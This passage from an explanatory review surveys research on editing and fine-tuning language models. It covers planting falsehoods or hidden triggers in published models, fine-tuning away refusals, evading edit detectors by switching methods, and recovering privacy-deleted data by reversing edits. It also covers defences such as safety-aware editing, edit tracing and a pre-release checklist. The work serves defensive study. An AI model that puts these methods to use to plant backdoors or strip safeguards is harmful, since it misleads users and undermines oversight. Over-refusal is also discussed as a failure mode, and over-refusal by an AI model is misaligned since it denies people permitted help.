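That would agree with Wen and Zhang (2025), who found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that freezing the layers associated with an edit considerably improved its retention. They also found that models forget edited facts much more readily than facts learned in pretraining. Even so, an edit often lasts long enough for a falsehood to carry over into versions that others build from the altered model. Hidden triggers may be more durable, since Youssef and colleagues cite work in which triggers inserted by editing survived fine-tuning.

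### Who checks an altered model?

Youssef and colleagues describe how someone could publish a model on a platform such as Hugging Face and truthfully say that fine-tuning has made it better at summarising news, after also editing in a political falsehood. In 2025, such platforms did not verify that the training a publisher described was the only change made to a model. Some altered models also had names similar to the original's. The EU's AI Act requires protection against malicious alteration, but most of the other rules that Youssef and colleagues reviewed dealt mainly with training and its data.

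They argue that editing open models is a risk even if most people use closed models such as ChatGPT, which outsiders can't edit in this way. Journalists and organisations with sensitive data often prefer to run open models themselves, and many more people read what those models write. An employee with access to the weights could also edit a closed model. These routes to harm are plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how often anyone has used them.

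The lack of verification affects fine-tuning too. The same platform would accept a fine-tuned model that had lost its refusals, and Youssef and colleagues want verification to cover fine-tunes and adapters.

The usual tests for editing and fine-tuning also don't cover refusals. People who fine-tune a model mainly check how well it does their task. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also inspect the training data and test the model before anyone uses it. OpenAI screened such data in 2023, but to Qi and colleagues' knowledge, the screening did not catch their harmful examples. Even perfect screening for harmful data would not have stopped the Alpaca dataset, because its examples are benign.

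Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can edit or fine-tune it without going through a company. For closed models, fine-tuning is the more dangerous of the two. Qi and colleagues used it to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals without access to the model's weights, whereas the editing method ROME can't run without them.

A single planted falsehood is easier to hide with editing than a general weakening of refusals is with fine-tuning. A tester can detect weakened refusals with almost any standard set of harmful requests, unless the bad behaviour depends on a hidden trigger. To find the falsehood, the tester has to ask about the right subject.

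## What reduces the risk?

Long runs of harmless edits can damage a model's refusals, and adding a safety term to the edit can prevent most of that damage. The term helps less when the edits teach harmful answers. Someone who receives an edited model can sometimes undo the change without the original weights, but the best evidence for this comes from single edits with ROME.

### Building refusal into the edit

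Wang and colleagues propose SAME (Safety-Aware Model Editing), which modifies the usual locate-then-edit calculation. It first estimates how the model's internal state differs between complying and refusing.

To do this, they took harmful questions from a public safety dataset and gave each one to the model twice. One version came with an instruction that demanded a response, the other with an instruction to refuse anything harmful. They kept the questions for which both instructions worked, and recorded the model's internal state at the last edited layer. This gives pairs of states, $x_i$ for complying and $y_i$ for refusing. The safety transformation is the linear map $T(x) = Ax + b$ that best turns the first kind of state into the second, which means that it minimises

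$$\sum_i \|y_i - T(x_i)\|^2 .$$

For any internal state $h$, the safety direction is the unit vector

$$d(h) = \frac{T(h)-h}{\|T(h)-h\|},$$

which points from the current state towards the state the model would have if it were refusing. Each edit gets its own direction, because $d$ depends on $h$.

SAME uses this direction twice. A locate-then-edit method first looks for a change $\Delta h$ in the internal state that makes the new answer probable. SAME adds a reward for moving in the safety direction, so it maximises

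$$\log P(\text{new answer}\mid h+\Delta h) + \alpha\,\Delta h^\top d(h).$$

SAME then computes the weight change, adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}d(h)$ to each edit's residual in the last edited layer so that the weights also push the output towards refusal. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two rewards. SAME also uses null-space projection, but it protects harmful questions that the original model refused as well as ordinary Wikipedia text.

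In the earlier two-number example, the residual was $(0,-2)$, and the refusal score of a harmful request with an overlap of 0.6 fell from 0.8 to −0.4. With the safety direction $(0,1)$ and $\beta = 2$, the residual becomes $(0,-1)$. The score then falls only to 0.2, so the model still refuses. But the edited subject also receives only half the shift it needs. Wang and colleagues used $\beta$ values of 0.3 and 0.5, which have a weaker effect.

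They report that the linear map predicts the refusing state almost perfectly on held-out pairs, with an $R^2$ of 0.9998. But both states in a pair come from the same question, so they may be nearly identical to begin with, and a map that changed nothing might also score well.

### How much refusal SAME preserves

With harmless edits, SAME worked as intended. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of unsafe responses stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% through 2,500 CounterFact edits, compared with 12.3% before editing and a peak of 21.0% with AlphaEdit. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the rate fell from 9.7% before editing to 5.8% after 3,500 edits. The model may have become safer, or it may have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind. Wang and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so we can't tell which.

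They also mixed harmful edits into runs of 1,000 edits. Each harmful edit paired a question such as "Are you a racist?" with a compliant answer. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses after editing.

| Model | Share of harmful edits | NSE | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 28.7 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 37.4 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 31.7 |
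| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 54.7 | 55.4 | 61.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% | 25.7 | 10.9 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 29.7 | 21.6 | 53.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 39.1 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20% | 26.7 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 29.1 | 42.0 | 39.9 | 17.4 |

SAME had the lowest rate in every row, but on Llama much of the damage remained. In a separate test with 100 harmful edits and no harmless ones, Llama's rate more than doubled with SAME, from 12.3% to 25.7%, and rose to 34.3% with MEMIT and 48.6% with AlphaEdit. Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 9.7% to 10.6% with SAME. Wang and colleagues describe SAME's results in this test as very close to the unedited models', which fits Qwen3-4B but not Llama.

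SAME also resisted an attack in which a second model escalated its requests over as many as ten rounds of conversation. When half the edits were harmful, the attack succeeded in 1 of 82 conversations with SAME, 23 with MEMIT and 43 with AlphaEdit. There is no figure for the unedited model.

It's unclear how often this protection against harmful edits would matter. An attacker who edits a model on their own computer will use MEMIT instead. SAME would be more useful to a company that applies edits for its customers, or to a developer whose batch of corrections accidentally contains a few harmful items. It isn't designed to stop false facts, and may treat them as ordinary updates because, as Wang and colleagues point out, misinformation often looks harmless.

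### Which part of SAME does the work?

Wang and colleagues tested removing the safety direction on two models, and it made a clear difference on only one. With 20% harmful edits, removing it from both steps raised Llama's unsafe rate from 31.7% to 42.0%. On Qwen3-4B, the rate rose only from 10.6% to 13.3%, which is close to sampling noise, and remained far below AlphaEdit's 53.6%. Most of SAME's advantage over AlphaEdit on Qwen3-4B must therefore have come from something else, probably the projection that protects refused questions. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit just by adding such questions to AlphaEdit's protected sample.

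The main drawback is that edits carry over less well to rephrased questions. In the same test on Llama, the safety direction reduced generalization from 94.2% to 89.8%, while efficacy stayed above 99%. After 1,000 harmless zsRE edits to Qwen3-4B, SAME's generalization was 87.8%, compared with about 94% for the other methods. SAME also preserved neighbouring facts less well in the longest run on Llama, where its locality after 2,500 edits was 66.8%, compared with 74.3% for MEMIT. MMLU scores were about as good as with the other methods, and much better than AlphaEdit's on Qwen3-4B. After a one-off preparation of about 39 minutes, SAME took 421 seconds to make 100 edits, compared with 407 for MEMIT.

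### Correcting the model as it answers

A developer can also leave the edited weights alone and adjust the model's output as it is generated. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) describes one such method, SafeInfer, which changes how the model generates each response rather than filtering the finished text. In principle, SafeInfer can run on an edited model without any record of what the edit changed.

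Banerjee tested it with HarmEval, a set of about 550 questions in 11 categories that violate common usage policies. Attack success and over-refusal were both lowest at about the same setting of the method, so reducing one did not require increasing the other. But the tests used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

This kind of protection suits a company that runs the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without SafeInfer, and the model will still lack any refusals that the edit destroyed.

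### Reading the edit from the weights

Once a model has been released, an investigator may have only the edited weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that these weights can be enough to work out which answer the edit inserted.

EditScope, a tracing method, treats the edited matrix as an input. It uses matrices from hundreds of single edits to a model. It inserts these matrices into the model one at a time, gives the model a fixed, meaningless prompt of five newly invented tokens, and trains the other weights of that layer until the model outputs the object of the edit. After training on 600 matrices, the model could also output the object for matrices it had not seen.

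For ROME edits, the method named the right object 99% of the time on GPT2-XL, 98% on GPT-J, 96% on Llama-3-8B and 91% on Qwen2.5-7B. For kinds of relation absent from the training data, accuracy was still between 87% and nearly 100%. Results were similar for r-ROME, an improved version of ROME. The paper also reports that the method extends to MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

Learning only the inserted answer, such as "Paris", may not help an investigator much, because they still don't know which subject the model now associates with it. The training edits in these experiments also started from the clean model, and someone who has that model can put the original matrix back. Tracing would be most useful if the original developer trained the tool in advance and gave it to people who download altered versions.

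### Undoing an edit without the original model

Reversal needs no training. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

$$\hat W = \sigma_1 a_1b_1^\top + \sigma_2 a_2b_2^\top + \dots$$

Here the $a_i$ and $b_i$ are unit vectors, and each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of its part. A ROME edit is itself a rank-one change, and it has to be strong to override what the model learned in training. It may dominate one of the first few parts, in which case deleting those parts would delete the edit.

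Suppose the original matrix is the identity in 1,000 dimensions, so it has 1,000 parts of strength 1, and an edit raises the strength of one part to 11. Deleting that part removes the whole edit and a thousandth of the original matrix. Real edits align less exactly with the strongest part. On GPT2-XL, the two were almost parallel, with a similarity of 0.98, but on Llama-3-8B the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several parts.

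Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits. They deleted either the strongest part or the 15 strongest parts. The table shows how often the model still gave the edited answer afterwards, and how often it gave its original answer again.

| Model | Edited answer, 1 deleted | Original answer, 1 deleted | Edited answer, 15 deleted | Original answer, 15 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 7.4% | 87.1% | 1.0% | 93.9% |
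| GPT-J | 60.7% | 32.3% | 2.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 31.9% | 24.5% | 62.6% |

The method is better at removing the edited answer than at restoring the original, and it works less well on the newer models. The test compared only the next token, so a longer answer might start correctly and then go wrong. Youssef and colleagues report that reversal also works for other editing methods and for batches and sequences of edits.

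They present this as a defence, but the same procedure could defeat an edit meant to protect privacy. If a developer uses ROME to replace Alice's phone number, someone with only the edited weights could delete the strongest parts of the matrix and ask the model for the number again. The success rate might be lower than in the experiment, which used ordinary facts, because a phone number is several tokens long. The decoy defence probably wouldn't prevent this, since it still leaves a strong rank-one change in the matrix.

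### Detectors depend on the editing method

Mao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones, using the model's outputs and internal states. On GPT2-XL, it detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. Output probabilities alone were enough to detect IKE edits. They report that the detectors need training for each editing method and generalise poorly to other methods. An attacker could avoid detection by using a new method or altering an old one.

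EditScope may have the same weakness because it also learns from examples of edits. Mao and colleagues also conclude that weight edits are hard to revert without the original model, but they tested reversal only on edits made through the prompt, where recovery was partial and unstable. The reversal results contradict their conclusion for single ROME edits.

For now, the most dependable check is to compare the model's weights with a trusted copy of the original, which works for any editing method. Someone who has only the altered model has to rely on detection methods known to work on only a few kinds of edit.

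### Can an edit strengthen refusals?

If a small weight change can insert a fact, it might also be able to insert a refusal. *EVA* describes a way to do this with the MEMIT formula, using the harmful concept as the subject and the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" as the object.

For each harmful request in HarmBench, GPT-4o picks out the harmful word, such as "hack". The method averages the key for that word over several sentences that contain it. It then searches for a value that makes the model refuse, while penalizing changes to the model's output on harmless prompts, and writes the key and value into the weights.

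The researchers attacked five models using three kinds of jailbreak and four sets of harmful requests. The next table gives the average success rate of the attacks. The last attack column gives the rate for new jailbreaks that the attackers designed against the edited model. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model | Attack success before | After | After, with new attacks | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
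|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 6.77 | 6.84 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.89 | 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.93 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.79 | 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 8.82 | 8.48 |

These are large improvements for a method that took 0.4 hours to apply to Vicuna. But four of the five models became somewhat worse at conversation, and the tests leave out the most obvious risk, which is that the model will refuse harmless requests. If an edit ties the word "hack" to a refusal, the model may also refuse to explain a kitchen hack. XSTest consists largely of such cases, but the paper reports no results on it or on any similar benchmark. Its arithmetic and summarisation tests would rarely contain a word that triggers the edit.

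The paper's experiments with models that also read images suggest that the concern is real. Editing one image token left InternVL3.5-8B's general ability score unchanged at 69.3, but editing two lowered it to 45.4 and editing three lowered it to 19.7. The researchers say that editing too many image tokens leads to over-refusal.

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results for two other methods. DINM adjusts the layer where safe and unsafe responses differ, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. With strong DINM edits, unsafe responses almost disappeared on six open models. On three of them, Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B, this was because nearly all the output was repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." Only Qwen2-7B became safer without noticeable repetition. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left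 more unsafe responses.

They then applied ten DINM edits in a row, each against a different attack, and counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures. Only Llama2-7B improved steadily. Some models broke down, and on Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another and unsafe responses increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

Most of the benefits also failed to carry over to other languages. Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the exception. Human reviewers counted 88 successful attacks out of 100 in English before editing and 3 after, and the same edits left only 2 successful attacks when the team translated the prompts into Chinese. With FT-M, 41 of the Chinese attacks still worked after editing in English, and 82 still worked after editing in Chinese.

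The two papers don't directly contradict each other. EVA calculates its weight change in one step and limits its effect on existing knowledge, while DINM and FT-M train the weights repeatedly. This may explain why DINM and FT-M cause more breakdowns. EVA's good MT-Bench scores rule out a general collapse into repetition, but not garbled responses to harmful requests, which a safety classifier would probably count as successful defences. Dong and colleagues looked for such responses but didn't measure over-refusal either.

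The choice of which components to edit may also matter. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between a model's internal outputs when it refuses and when it complies, then changes only the components that already contribute to that difference. For safety, these were mostly a few attention heads, which ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do not edit. At equal general ability, the method's safety results were 17.2% better on average than those of the best alternative that adjusts internal states during use. The paper also reports a poorer trade-off between behaviour and ability for AlphaEdit. Methods built to store facts in feed-forward layers may be poorly suited to strengthening refusals unless a harmful word can take the place of the fact's subject, as in EVA.

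### What to check before releasing an edited model

No single test covers all the failures that researchers have found. The checks below need both the original and the edited model, which a developer will normally have.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Send the same harmful requests to both models, several times each | Lost refusals |
| Send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest's | Over-refusal |
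| Let the model write full answers and count garbled ones separately | A broken model that scores as safe |
| Write harmful requests that mention the edited people, places or companies | Lost refusals limited to the edited subject |
| Repeat the harmful requests in other languages and with known jailbreaks | Refusals that survive only in plain English |
| Ask related factual questions and run a test of general ability | Damage to other knowledge |
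| Ask for deleted data with reworded and shortened prompts, and with the strongest parts of the edited matrix removed | Private data that someone can still recover |
| Search for any new names, numbers and addresses that the model produces | Exposure of somebody else's data |
| Try to identify the edited subjects from the weight change | A release that reveals whose data the developer edited |

The last check matters only if people can get both sets of weights. The check before it is harder than it sounds. In Wang and colleagues' examples, models that had learned harmful answers gave six different home addresses for the same actor. Most were probably invented, but an invented address can still match a stranger's home.

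Judges need to read whole responses. In another of those examples, the edited Llama model refused to explain how to create a fake identity, then gave advice on doing it. A test that checked only the opening words would have counted this as a refusal.

A test that finds no lost refusals can still miss some. If the original model refuses 200 harmful requests and the edited model also refuses them all, the true share of lost refusals could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 requests. The smaller test is probably enough for a handful of factual corrections, since they are unlikely to do much harm. The larger one is worth running after thousands of edits, or after any edit that touches a sensitive topic.

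If a check fails, the developer can test a random weight change of the same size as the edit to help choose a remedy. If the random change fails too, a method that makes smaller updates might solve the problem. If only the real edit fails, a safety term like SAME's has a better chance of helping.
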